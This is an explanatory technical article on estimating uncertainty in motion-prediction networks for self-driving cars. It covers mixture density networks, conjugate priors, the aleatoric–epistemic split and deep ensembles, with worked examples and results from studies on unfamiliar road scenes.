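# Bayesian Mixtures with Conjugate Priors for Uncertainty on Unfamiliar Inputs in Learned Predictors

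## What a learned predictor reports, and the two kinds of uncertainty in it

A learned predictor is a function, now usually a neural network, that engineers fit to recorded examples and then apply to new cases. Many predictors output a probability distribution over outcomes instead of a single answer. A common choice is a mixture of Gaussians, a weighted sum of bell-shaped curves, each with its own centre and spread. A Bayesian mixture with conjugate priors also treats those centres and spreads as uncertain. It is meant to widen the forecast when the input is unlike the training data, using formulas that need no sampling.

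The running example is motion prediction, the part of a self-driving system that forecasts where other road users will go. A car is entering a roundabout. The predictor receives the car's track over the past second or two, a map and the tracks of nearby vehicles, and outputs a distribution over the car's position three seconds ahead. That position may be on any of several exits. *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (Lu, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example, in which a car inside a roundabout may hold its speed or accelerate, and the places it can reach form separate clusters, called modes.

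### Why one bell curve is not enough

Suppose only two exits matter, half the drivers take each, and cars scatter around each exit with a standard deviation of 1 metre. The exits are 20 metres apart, at −10 and +10 on the line between them. A single Gaussian with the same mean and variance is centred at 0 and has a variance of 1 + 100 = 101, or a standard deviation of about 10 metres. Its peak is at the midpoint, where no car goes, and its density at the exits is roughly an eighth of the true density. *A Mutual Information Lower Bound for Multimodal Regression Active Learning* (Guilhoto, Kaushal and Perdikaris, 2026) gives this inflated variance as the reason for using mixtures.

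A mixture puts one component on each exit. With $x$ for everything the predictor receives and $y$ for the future position, its density is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)\,\mathcal N\!\left(y\mid \mu_k(x),\,\Lambda_k(x)^{-1}\right),\qquad \pi_k(x)\ge 0,\quad \sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x)=1.$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the mean of component $k$, $\pi_k$ is its weight, and $\Lambda_k$ is its precision, the inverse of the covariance $\Sigma_k$. High precision means a narrow component. Written out for $D$ dimensions, each Gaussian is

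$$\mathcal N(y\mid\mu,\Lambda^{-1})=\frac{|\Lambda|^{1/2}}{(2\pi)^{D/2}}\exp\!\left\{-\tfrac12\,(y-\mu)^{\top}\Lambda\,(y-\mu)\right\},$$

where the $\pi$ without a subscript is the ordinary constant. For positions on a road $D=2$, so a component takes six numbers: one weight, two coordinates for the mean and three entries for the symmetric precision matrix. A network with three components therefore outputs eighteen numbers per scene.

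The sum also describes a process that first draws an exit $k$ with probability $\pi_k$ and then draws a position around $\mu_k$. Lu and colleagues interpret the sum this way and assume that each recorded position comes from one dominant intention of the driver, which the data does not label.

### Chance and ignorance

The driver's choice of exit is an example of aleatoric uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for dice), which is the spread in outcomes that remains however much data we collect. *Stochasticity in Motion* (Distelzweig, Look et al., 2024) gives the example of a T-junction where a car is equally likely to turn left or right. Someone with millions of recordings could confirm that the odds are even but still couldn't tell which way the next driver will turn.

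Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the predictor's parameters, which more relevant data would reduce. It should matter most on an out-of-distribution (OOD) input, one unlike the training data. For a predictor trained only on recordings from a large roundabout, OOD inputs include a miniature roundabout with a painted dot for an island and a familiar roundabout seen through a failing sensor. Distelzweig and colleagues created OOD scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, by reversing the target car's past track, shuffling it, blanking half of every vehicle's history, or deleting three quarters of the lanes. They also observe that most trajectory predictors model only aleatoric uncertainty.

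Bayesian statistics represents uncertainty about parameters $\theta$ with a probability distribution. The prior $p(\theta)$ describes how plausible each value of $\theta$ is before any data, and the likelihood $p(\text{data}\mid\theta)$ is the probability of the data given that value. Multiplying the two and rescaling the result to total one gives the posterior, $p(\theta\mid\text{data})$. The posterior predictive forecasts a new outcome by averaging the forecasts from all values of $\theta$, weighted by the posterior.

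For most models, the rescaling requires an integral that has no closed form. A conjugate prior avoids this problem because the posterior belongs to the same family as the prior, so updating only changes a few parameters. For a coin of unknown bias, a Beta$(a,b)$ prior followed by $h$ heads and $t$ tails gives a Beta$(a+h,\,b+t)$ posterior. The prior's $a$ and $b$ are called pseudo-counts because they act like heads and tails already observed. For a Gaussian with unknown mean and precision, the conjugate prior is the Normal–Wishart distribution.

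### Splitting the variance

The law of total variance separates the two kinds of uncertainty in a forecast:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}[y\mid x]}_{\text{total}}=\underbrace{\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[\operatorname{Var}[y\mid x,\theta]\big]}_{\text{expected noise}}+\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}_{\theta}\big[\mathbb E[y\mid x,\theta]\big]}_{\text{variance of the mean}}$$

The subscript $\theta$ marks an average or a variance over the posterior. In *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017) applied the law to neural networks, calling the variance of the mean "epistemic" and the expected noise "aleatoric". The same identity holds for two-dimensional positions, with covariance matrices in place of variances, as *Functional Distribution Networks (FDN)* (2025) sets out.

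The coin shows how the split distinguishes two situations that have the same forecast. With heads scored as 1 and tails as 0, a Beta(1, 1) prior makes every bias equally plausible. The forecast for the next toss is one half, and its variance of 0.25 divides into about 0.167 of expected noise and 0.083 of variance of the mean. After 98 tosses, 49 of each kind, the forecast is still one half and the total variance is still 0.25, but the variance of the mean has fallen to about 0.0025.

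What the variance terms mean depends on which quantity is averaged over. The earlier sum 1 + 100 = 101 follows the same law, but averages over the driver's exit instead of $\theta$. The 100 is the spread between exits, which is aleatoric because more data would not remove it. A wide mixture therefore does not indicate epistemic uncertainty. If the predictor keeps a single fitted value of $\theta$, the variance of the mean over $\theta$ is zero for every input, however unfamiliar.

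Variance can also miss real disagreement. Guilhoto and colleagues point out that two hypotheses may share a mean and a variance while placing their modes differently. The two-exit mixture and the broad Gaussian from the example do exactly that: a posterior split evenly between them has no variance of the mean at all, though they disagree about where the car can be. For this reason many researchers use entropy, the average of $-\log p(y)$ under the forecast, and measure epistemic uncertainty by the mutual information between outcome and parameters:

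$$I(y;\theta\mid x)=H(y\mid x)-\mathbb E_{\theta}\big[H(y\mid x,\theta)\big].$$

The mutual information between the outcome and the parameters is the entropy of the averaged forecast minus the average entropy of the individual forecasts. It is zero only when all plausible parameter values give the same forecast. It is harder to compute when the individual forecasts are Gaussian, because their average is a Gaussian mixture, whose entropy has no closed form.

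### Objections to the split

Researchers dispute the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, partly because what counts as "irreducible" depends on what the predictor observes. *JUCAL* (2026) notes that measuring additional features can shrink aleatoric uncertainty, as seeing the car's indicator would in the roundabout example. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point about a coin toss, which someone who knew its full physical state could predict better than chance.

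Researchers also use the word "epistemic" for different quantities. *Position* (2025) considers a learner who has narrowed a probability down to either 0 or 1. A measure based on disagreement is at its maximum here, because the two candidates are as far apart as possible, while a measure based on how many candidates remain would be low. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) attribute much of the confusion to the use of two words for many distinct quantities. One claim they call misleading, an influential one from 2017, is that epistemic uncertainty rises away from the training data and aleatoric uncertainty does not. The driving experiments support their criticism. When Distelzweig and colleagues ran an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks, on their altered scenes, the median aleatoric estimate rose in every case.

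Young (2026) raises a sharper objection in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, a single-author preprint, using a simple counterexample. Inputs are 0 or 1, and all training data is at input 0, where the outcomes are fair coin flips. A single hidden bit, itself set by a fair coin flip, determines the outcome at input 1. The training data carries no information about that bit, so the mutual information at input 1 stays at $\log 2$ however many training examples there are. A single observation at input 1 would reduce it to zero. Mutual information, the usual measure, therefore classes all of this uncertainty as epistemic, but the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that vanishes with more training data, excludes it. Young proposes three categories: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more of the same data removes, and epistemic uncertainty that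 only data from elsewhere removes.

The proof refutes a common definition, but it is not a reason to avoid using the measure on unfamiliar inputs. A forecast for miniature roundabouts *should* stay uncertain however many large ones the training set contains, which is why the earlier definition specifies relevant data. Young also argues that in a noisy version of the example, the number of samples needed grows as $1/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of the training data that comes from the region in question. If one recording in 100,000 shows a miniature roundabout, ten thousand more recordings from the same source will do very little to reduce the uncertainty.

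### What the accuracy scores measure

Motion predictors compete on accuracy, and the standard scores let each predictor submit several paths, here six. Let $\hat y^{(j)}_t$ be the position on path $j$ at time step $t$, $y_t$ the car's true position and $T$ the number of steps. The minimum average displacement error (minADE) and minimum final displacement error (minFDE) are

$$\mathrm{minADE}_6=\min_{1\le j\le 6}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big\lVert \hat y^{(j)}_t-y_t\big\rVert,\qquad \mathrm{minFDE}_6=\min_{1\le j\le 6}\ \big\lVert \hat y^{(j)}_T-y_T\big\rVert .$$

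Both are in metres, and benchmarks average them over all test scenes. The miss rate is the share of scenes in which minFDE exceeds 2 metres, a threshold that Lu and colleagues take from the Argoverse driving dataset. If the six paths end 0.8, 4, 7, 11, 12 and 15 metres from the truth, minFDE is 0.8 metres, so the scene is not a miss.

None of these formulas contains a weight or a precision, so multiplying every covariance by 25 while keeping the same six paths leaves all three scores unchanged. Taking the minimum also ignores the five worse paths, however much probability the predictor gave them. Each score requires the true path, so it can't be computed until three seconds after the prediction, too late to warn the vehicle. A predictor's scores on unfamiliar roads therefore don't show whether its stated uncertainty would give useful warning there.

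Judging the uncertainty takes a separate comparison, such as checking whether it rises with the error. On unaltered nuScenes scenes, Distelzweig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between total uncertainty and minADE (over five paths) for an ensemble of three different networks, and 0.28 for the epistemic part alone. Both correlations are modest, since even 0.38 corresponds to only about a seventh of the variance in error.

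Another option is to mix familiar and unfamiliar inputs and see whether the epistemic estimate distinguishes them. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, describe this as a standard test. The score is the probability that a randomly drawn unfamiliar input receives a higher value than a randomly drawn familiar one, so guessing scores 0.5. In the driving experiments, the ensemble did reasonably well by a rougher standard, since its median epistemic estimate on altered scenes was above the upper quartile for unaltered ones, except where the alteration blanked half the history. However, an ensemble requires training and running several networks. A mixture with conjugate priors is meant to give the same warning from formulas, and the open question is whether its reported uncertainty grows when the input is unfamiliar.

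## Why mixture parameters fitted as single values mislead on unseen inputs

The usual way to make a neural network output a mixture of Gaussians is the mixture density network, which Bishop introduced in *Mixture Density Networks* (1994). An input $x$, such as a car's recent track and the map, passes through an ordinary network. The last layer produces a list of unrestricted numbers $z$, and fixed formulas turn these into the parameters of the mixture:

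$$\pi_k=\frac{\exp(z^{\pi}_k)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z^{\pi}_j)},\qquad \sigma_k=\exp(z^{\sigma}_k),\qquad \mu_k=z^{\mu}_k .$$

The first formula, called softmax, ensures that the mixture weights are positive and sum to one. The exponential keeps each width positive. Bishop gave each component the same width in every direction, so $\Sigma_k=\sigma_k^2 I$ and each component needs $D+2$ numbers.

Training then adjusts the network's internal parameters $w$ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values under which the recorded outcomes are most probable. With $N$ recorded pairs $(x_n,y_n)$, this amounts to minimising the loss

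$$E(w)=-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k(x_n)\,\mathcal N\!\left(y_n\mid\mu_k(x_n),\,\sigma_k^2(x_n)I\right).$$

The result is a point estimate, a single fitted value for each parameter with no record of how uncertain that value is.

Bishop tested mixture density networks on a two-jointed robot arm that can reach many positions with its elbow either up or down. A conventional network averaged the two solutions and missed the target by 0.0578 (root mean square, for an arm one unit long), compared with 0.0053 for a mixture density network with two components. He drew the 1,000 test positions the same way as the 1,000 training positions, so the experiment did not cover unfamiliar inputs.

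### Fixed paths in motion prediction

Chai, Sapp and colleagues (2019), in *MultiPath*, adapted the idea to traffic at the self-driving company Waymo. They start from a fixed set of typical paths, called anchors, which they find by clustering the training data or by sampling the possible paths evenly. At a roundabout one anchor might curve towards the first exit and another towards the second. For each anchor $a^k$ the network outputs a weight and, at every time step $t$, an offset and a covariance:

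$$y_t\mid k,x\;\sim\;\mathcal N\!\left(a^k_t+\mu^k_t(x),\;\Sigma^k_t(x)\right).$$

During training, the loss includes only the anchor nearest to the path the car took. Fixing the anchors avoids a common failure of mixtures learned from scratch. On a synthetic three-way junction, a rival method with five free paths used only one or two of them. Chai and colleagues describe the covariance as aleatoric uncertainty.

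### What the loss leaves unconstrained

The derivative of the loss shows what a fitted width measures. Let $r_k$ be the responsibility of component $k$, the probability that a given observation came from it. For one training case,

$$\frac{\partial E_n}{\partial z^{\sigma}_k}=r_k\left(D-\frac{\lVert y_n-\mu_k\rVert^2}{\sigma_k^2}\right).$$

With unlimited data and a fully flexible network, this derivative averages to zero at every input, which gives

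$$\sigma_k^2(x)=\frac{\mathbb E\big[r_k\,\lVert y-\mu_k\rVert^2\mid x\big]}{D\;\mathbb E\big[r_k\mid x\big]} .$$

(Bishop's printed version omits the $D$ that his derivative requires.) The fitted variance is therefore the typical squared residual of the outcomes that belong to the component. The numerator and denominator are both averages, so the number of cases cancels.

The loss also uses the network's output only at the training inputs $x_1,\dots,x_N$. At other inputs, the covariance depends on how the network extends the fitted pattern, which varies with its architecture and initial weights.

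Bishop writes the probability of a recorded pair as $p(y\mid x)\,p(x)$, where $p(x)$ measures how common the input is. He leaves $p(x)$ out of the loss because it does not depend on the network's parameters, and this removes the information about how familiar an input is. He also remarks that $p(x)$ is important for validating a trained network's predictions.

Suppose a network is trained on 10,000 cars entering a large roundabout and none entering a miniature one. For both roundabouts, it outputs one dominant component with a standard deviation of 1.5 metres. At the large roundabout, the network estimates this value from 10,000 residuals, and the data determine the component's centre to within about $1.5/\sqrt{10{,}000}=0.015$ metres. At the miniature roundabout, it extrapolates both the centre and the width. A planner receives the same numbers in both cases, so entropy, total variance and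 any other score computed from them are also the same. No threshold or later rescaling of the output can therefore separate the two scenes.

A network may still report a wider spread on an unfamiliar scene. Distelzweig and colleagues found that their median aleatoric estimates rose on altered scenes, but maximum likelihood does not ensure this.

### When the fit itself goes wrong

Sparse data can even make the fitted width too small. The maximum-likelihood variance of a single Gaussian fitted freely to $n$ observations is on average $(n-1)/n$ of the true variance, which is half for two observations and zero for one. A network softens this effect because neighbouring inputs share parameters, but Bishop still warns of artificially small widths where data is sparse. *Inferring ocean transport statistics with probabilistic neural networks* (2023) notes that there are too few observations at any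 one input value for the large-sample guarantees of maximum likelihood to apply.

In the extreme case, a component collapses onto a single observation $y_n$. When its centre is exactly on $y_n$, its density there is $(2\pi\sigma_k^2)^{-D/2}$. In two dimensions, shrinking $\sigma_k$ from 1 metre to 1 centimetre adds $2\ln 100\approx 9.2$ to the log-likelihood, and every further hundredfold cut adds the same again. A second, broad component keeps the density at the other observations above zero. The likelihood therefore has no maximum, and a sufficiently flexible network can push it towards infinity by memorising one car. Bishop says that the exponential formula avoids widths of zero, but $\sigma_k$ can still approach zero as $z^{\sigma}_k$ falls. Engineers can impose a minimum width, but a fixed minimum is the same for every input and so carries no information about the amount of data.

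Unused components cause a less visible problem. The loss gradients for a component's mean and width are multiplied by its responsibility, so a component with almost no responsibility in any training scene gets almost no correction. Bishop expected surplus components to do little harm because the network can give them tiny weights, and his preliminary experiments supported this. On an unseen input, however, the network extrapolates the weights too, so a neglected component can regain weight with a mean and covariance that the training data barely shaped.

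In MultiPath, the covariance of a rare anchor, such as a U-turn, depends on the few training scenes in which that anchor was nearest to the true trajectory. Its successor, *MultiPath++* (2021), replaces the fixed anchors with learned ones and notes that in any given scene, most fixed anchors fit poorly, receive low probability and are discarded.

### Extrapolation far from the data

For one common class of networks, mathematicians can say what happens far from the training data. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs $\max(0,t)$, and a network built from such units divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, with a linear formula in each. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that any straight line running outwards from the origin eventually enters one region and stays there.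 Beyond that point, the numbers that enter the softmax grow or shrink at constant rates. Unless two of the rates are identical, one number pulls ahead, and for almost every direction

$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty}\ \max_k\,\pi_k(\alpha x)=1 .$$

Far enough from the training data, the predictor puts nearly all its probability on one exit. Hein and colleagues proved this for classifiers, whose probabilities come from the same formula as mixture weights.

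The same lemma applies to the widths $\sigma_k$. If $\log\sigma_k$ is an output of a ReLU network, it eventually equals $a+b\alpha$ along such a line, for some constants $a$ and $b$. Over ten more units of distance, a width of 1 metre then grows to about 20 metres if $b=0.3$ and shrinks to about 5 centimetres if $b=-0.3$. No data in the outer region determines the sign of $b$.

The theorem applies only to inputs that can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues point out that it does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a fixed range. Speeds and lane positions also have practical limits. A miniature roundabout may be unlike anything in the training data even when its numerical values are well within the training range. The proof also does not cover transformers, which many recent motion predictors use, because their attention layers are not piecewise linear. The theorem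 shows that confident extrapolation is built into some designs, but experiments are needed to find out how badly real predictors do on unfamiliar roads.

### Tests on unfamiliar scenes

Filos and colleagues built a benchmark of unfamiliar road layouts in 2020, and researchers have since tested newer predictors more systematically. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) divided about 45,000 scenes from Waymo's public driving data in several ways. They trained four transformer predictors on each division, along with a simple baseline that sees only the target car's own track. After an even random split, the average minFDE (the end-point error of the best of six predicted paths) was 0.6% higher on the test scenes than on the validation scenes.

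They then held back particular kinds of scene for testing. Average minFDE rose by 11% on the most safety-critical scenes, by 13% on unusual road layouts, and by 21% on scenes crowded with irrelevant road users. The researchers deleted those road users before the test. The result for road layouts is the most informative, because the withheld roads were mostly simple, straight corridors. The baseline's error fell there by about 5%, while the errors of the four larger predictors rose by 8% to 37%. Unfamiliarity therefore seems to explain the rise better than difficulty does. However, each model had only one training run per split, so the smaller differences may be noise.

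Navarro and colleagues measured errors in position but did not examine the reported covariances. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell (2026) examined covariances in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*, for pedestrian forecasts with a single Gaussian per time step. If a two-dimensional Gaussian forecast is right, 39% of true positions fall within one standard deviation of the mean and 86% within two. Their calibration error is the average gap between the expected and observed shares over 100 confidence levels. They trained one predictor by maximum likelihood twice, once on part of the scene they tested it on and once on only the other three scenes.

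| Test scene | Position error, trained on same scene | Position error, trained on other scenes | Calibration error, same scene | Calibration error, other scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 1.14 m | 0.93 m | 0.157 | 0.274 |
| HOTEL | 0.23 m | 0.56 m | 0.073 | 0.150 |
| ZARA | 0.32 m | 0.36 m | 0.089 | 0.103 |
| UNIV | 0.53 m | 0.62 m | 0.111 | 0.255 |
| Average | 0.56 m | 0.62 m | 0.109 | 0.196 |

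The average calibration error rose by 80%, while the position error rose by only 11%. On ETH, the smallest of the datasets, training on other scenes made the positions more accurate and the stated uncertainty less reliable. The calibration error ignores sign, so these figures don't show whether the unfamiliar forecasts were too narrow or too wide. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues designed a loss function to improve calibration. It roughly halved the average calibration error on familiar scenes, to 0.056, but cut it by only about a fifth on unfamiliar ones, to 0.152.

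Another kind of test measures whether a predictor's confidence can distinguish unfamiliar scenes from familiar ones. *Forecasting the Past* (De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis, 2026) used the Shifts dataset, whose 388,406 training sequences come from dry weather in Moscow. About a quarter of the test sequences come from other cities or from rain and snow. The confidence of a network trained to imitate recorded drivers ranked an unfamiliar scene above a familiar one 52.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. An ensemble of five such networks did so 52.1% of the time.

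De Vita and colleagues also trained a mixture density network to forecast the second half of a car's observed track from the first half. Because the second half has already happened, the system can compute the loss immediately. The loss scored 51% at recognising unfamiliar scenes, so the mixture's likelihood was almost useless for this even with the right answer available. The size of the loss's gradient at the network's final layer scored 71%, so the network did contain information about familiarity that the likelihood did not capture. But the gradient is not a dependable remedy, because on a second dataset unfamiliar manoeuvres often produced smaller gradients than familiar ones. The labels are also crude, since a dry street in Tel Aviv may look much like one in Moscow, so a perfect score would be an unreasonable target.

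In *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction* (2023), Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues had already concluded that motion predictors lack a measure of their own reliability. They added a separate model of how common a scene's internal features are, which in effect restores the $p(x)$ that the loss omits. Their method scored 56.8% in De Vita and colleagues' comparison.

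### Whether more data removes the problem

These predictors may need more varied training sets, but the evidence suggests that larger ones are not enough. Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, attribute poor performance on unfamiliar scenes partly to unbalanced data and too little diversity. Navarro and colleagues' random split supports this, because the extra error almost vanished when the training set covered the same range of scenes as the test set. Their other splits used training sets of the same size from the same source, so the improvement came from coverage rather than volume. The Shifts results are also consistent with this, since training on nearly 400,000 sequences from one city did not make confidence a useful signal elsewhere.

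Navarro and colleagues used only part of Waymo's data and did not vary the size of the training set. A much larger training set might have narrowed the gaps by making some unfamiliar scenes familiar, but the covariance would still be an extrapolation for scenes that remained unfamiliar.

It is also hard to know in advance which kinds of variety matter. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tests a far simpler predictor, which assumes that a car keeps its current velocity and draws a circle around the predicted end point. The researchers set the radius from past errors so that the circle should contain the true position 90% of the time. The 90th-percentile error was nearly the same in Boston (23.9 metres) and Singapore (23.7 metres). But a radius set on straight driving contained only 67% of the end points of turning cars,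 so data collection planned around new cities would have missed the more important change, from straight driving to turning.

Recalibration can correct stated uncertainty when data from the new setting is available. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) tested a predictor on five pedestrian scenes that it had not seen in training. After calibration on half of each scene's test data, prediction regions with a 90% target contained the true outcome 90.9% of the time on average. A car arriving at its first miniature roundabout cannot be recalibrated this way because it has no data from that setting.

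## What an ensemble's covariance measures and what it misses

Unlike recalibration, an ensemble needs no data from the new setting, because engineers take the differences between its networks' forecasts as a sign of uncertainty. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) train $M$ networks on the whole dataset, each of which outputs a mean and a variance. They vary only the random initial weights and the order of the training examples, and recommend five networks by default. An optional step also trains each network on slightly perturbed inputs.

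### The two parts of the covariance

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues treat the $M$ forecasts as an equally weighted mixture, then replace that mixture with a single Gaussian of the same mean and variance. In several dimensions, with $\mu_m$ and $\Sigma_m$ for the output of network $m$, this gives

$$\mu_*=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mu_m,\qquad \Sigma_*=\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\Sigma_m}_{\text{average covariance}}+\underbrace{\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}(\mu_m-\mu_*)(\mu_m-\mu_*)^{\top}}_{\text{spread of the means}} .$$

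This is the law of total variance again, with $M$ fitted networks used in place of the posterior, so the spread of their means is the epistemic part of the total variance.

Suppose five networks, all trained on large roundabouts, forecast how far a car will travel in three seconds at a miniature one. Their means are 10.0, 10.2, 9.9, 10.1 and 9.8 metres, and each predicts a variance of 0.25. The squared deviations from the overall mean of 10.0 are 0, 0.04, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.04, so the variance of the means is 0.10/5 = 0.02. Adding the predicted variance of 0.25 gives a total of 0.27, or a standard deviation of 0.52 metres.

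If the driver cuts straight across the painted dot and covers 14 metres, the true value is 4/0.52 ≈ 7.7 standard deviations from the forecast. With the first network alone it would be 8.0 standard deviations away, so adding the other four barely increases the forecast's uncertainty. To bring 14 metres within two standard deviations, the spread would have to be 3.75, almost 190 times its actual value.

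### Why the members agree on a wrong answer

For a true value $y$, the members' average squared error also splits in two:

$$\frac1M\sum_{m}(\mu_m-y)^2=(\mu_*-y)^2+\frac1M\sum_{m}(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2 .$$

In the example this is 16.02 = 16 + 0.02. The ensemble measures only the 0.02, because the 16 is error that its members share, and comparing their forecasts cannot reveal it.

The small number of networks is not the main problem. If the five means were independent draws from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the variance of that distribution would extend to about 0.21. Even with that value in place of 0.02, the true distance would be 5.9 standard deviations from the mean.

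The members make similar errors because they are trained in similar ways. No network's training data includes a miniature roundabout. The networks have the same architecture, so they extrapolate similarly, and the same loss, which rewards the same fit at the training inputs but leaves other inputs unconstrained. Training each network on a different sample of the data would make them less alike. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tried this with bootstrap samples, which are drawn with replacement and contain only about 63% of the distinct examples, but performance got worse. They leave other ways of reducing the correlation between members to future work.

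The spread measures how much the result depends on the random parts of training. A lack of data increases the spread only where it lets different runs reach different results. For example, if each run fits a straight line to three recorded cars by least squares, the loss has a single minimum, so every run that converges ends at the same line, whatever its starting point. The spread is then zero at every input, although three cars leave the line very uncertain.

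Neural networks do have many such places, which is why ensembles often work. In one test, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained networks on 20 noisy points from a cubic curve. The ensemble improved on a single network most clearly away from those points. In another, they trained networks on handwritten digits and tested them on letters, and the entropy of the forecasts rose as they added members. Yet the members agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1. A miniature roundabout could resemble a large one in the same way.

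Improving an ensemble's members can make their disagreement a weaker warning of error. Suppose each of the five networks were replaced by an average of ten separately trained ones. If their random differences were independent, the expected spread would fall tenfold, from 0.02 to 0.002 in the example, while the shared error of 4 metres would remain. A very large network might behave somewhat like such an average, because the random errors of its parts cancel out. Separately trained copies would then disagree less, even though their shared error on unfamiliar roads had not shrunk. This is a reason to retest how well disagreement warns of error whenever the networks grow.

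### Directions in which the spread is zero

The deviations $\mu_m-\mu_*$ sum to zero, so any one follows from the others. They span at most $M-1$ dimensions, so the spread matrix has rank at most $M-1$.

A small ensemble can show disagreement in only a few directions. This matters little for a single end point. Two networks show disagreement only along the line that joins their forecasts, but three are normally enough to cover both dimensions. But a path of thirty positions with two coordinates each has 60 dimensions, and five networks can disagree in at most four independent directions. In the other 56, the estimated epistemic variance is exactly zero, however unfamiliar the scene is.

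The total covariance can still be inverted, because the average covariance normally has full rank, but it has no extra width in those 56 directions. Engineers can compute a separate $2\times2$ spread at every time step, but this discards how errors at successive steps are correlated.

### Extra trouble with mixtures

So far each network has output one Gaussian. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues suggest a mixture density network where one Gaussian is too restrictive, but combining several mixtures is harder because the numbering of components is arbitrary. If two networks both place exits at −10 and +10 metres but list them in opposite order, averaging their first components gives a centre of 0 metres and a variance between centres of 100 square metres, although the two forecasts are identical.

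The components must therefore be matched across networks first. With three networks and six components each, there are $720^2=518{,}400$ possible matchings. Algorithms can search these efficiently, but sometimes no matching is right, because one network may use two components for an exit that another covers with one.

Pooling avoids the matching by putting all $MK$ components into one large mixture, with each weight divided by $M$. The result is a valid forecast, but its covariance combines the distance between the exits with the disagreement between the networks. Comparing the networks' overall means doesn't separate the two cleanly either. Suppose the exits are at −10 and +10, and one network gives the right-hand exit a probability of 0.7 while the other gives it 0.3. Their overall means are +4 and −4, and the spread is 16. If the exits are at −4 and +4 instead, the same disagreement about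 probability produces a spread of only 2.56.

Li, Li and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection in *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach*, where they compare a fork with a T-junction. At both, the driver chooses between left and right, and the entropy of the future position is the same. The variances are much smaller at the fork because its branches are closer together. Li and colleagues therefore measure uncertainty by entropy and replace the mixture with a heatmap, a grid in which the network gives each cell a probability. Averaging heatmaps requires no matching, and their entropy is a plain sum over cells. The researchers also warn that a network which adapts badly to a new road layout will treat ordinary driving there as rare. A high epistemic estimate may then reflect the new layout more than unusual driving.

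Distelzweig and colleagues kept the mixtures and estimated the two entropies in the mutual information by sampling. Their procedure takes each network's mixture over final positions, or fits one to its predicted paths, and draws $N'$ samples from it. The samples from network $m$ give that network's own entropy. All $N=MN'$ samples together give the entropy of the averaged forecast:

$$I\approx-\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log\!\Big(\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}p_m(y_n)\Big)+\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac1{N'}\sum_{n=1}^{N'}\log p_m\big(y^{(m)}_n\big).$$

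The density $p_m$ is network $m$'s forecast, and $y^{(m)}_n$ is a sample from it. Neither term depends on the order of the components.

The mutual information of $M$ equally weighted networks cannot exceed $\log M$, which is about 1.10 for three, whereas the covariance has no upper limit. Once the forecasts no longer overlap, moving them further apart does not increase the mutual information, so disagreements of 20 metres and 200 metres give practically the same value. Like the covariance, it also misses errors that all the networks share. For the five forecasts of about 10 metres, it is at most 0.04, out of a possible 1.61.

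### Which ensembles helped on altered scenes

Distelzweig and colleagues compared three-member ensembles built from the published motion predictors LaPred, PGP and LAformer. In the table below, position error is minADE over five paths on unaltered nuScenes scenes, and the last three columns give the correlation of each uncertainty estimate with that error.

| Members | Position error | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
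|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of each | 1.22 m | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Three PGP | 1.22 m | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Three LAformer | 1.20 m | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| Three LaPred | 1.34 m | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| PGP alone | 1.28 m | 0.27 | 0.27 | – |
| LAformer alone | 1.51 m | 0.26 | 0.26 | – |
| LaPred alone | 1.53 m | 0.15 | 0.15 | – |

On these familiar scenes, mixing architectures gave no clear advantage, and three copies of LAformer did about as well. In every comparison on the altered scenes, the mixed ensemble's error rose less than that of the single predictors, and its total uncertainty correlated better with the error. Ensembles with one architecture did better than the single predictors in most of these comparisons, but not all.

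The researchers also tested dropout ensembles, which need only one trained network and switch off different random parts of it for each forecast. On unaltered scenes, these had lower correlations than ensembles of separately trained copies of the same predictor (0.31 against 0.35 for PGP, for example). On altered scenes, the advantage of separate training largely disappeared. For two of the three architectures, dropout ensembles had higher correlations than the single predictors more often than separately trained ensembles did.

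These results fit the explanation that a common architecture leads to common errors, but they don't isolate that effect. The ensembles chose their five paths with a method that minimises expected error, while the single predictors submitted their five most probable paths, so part of the ensembles' gain over them may come from the selection method.

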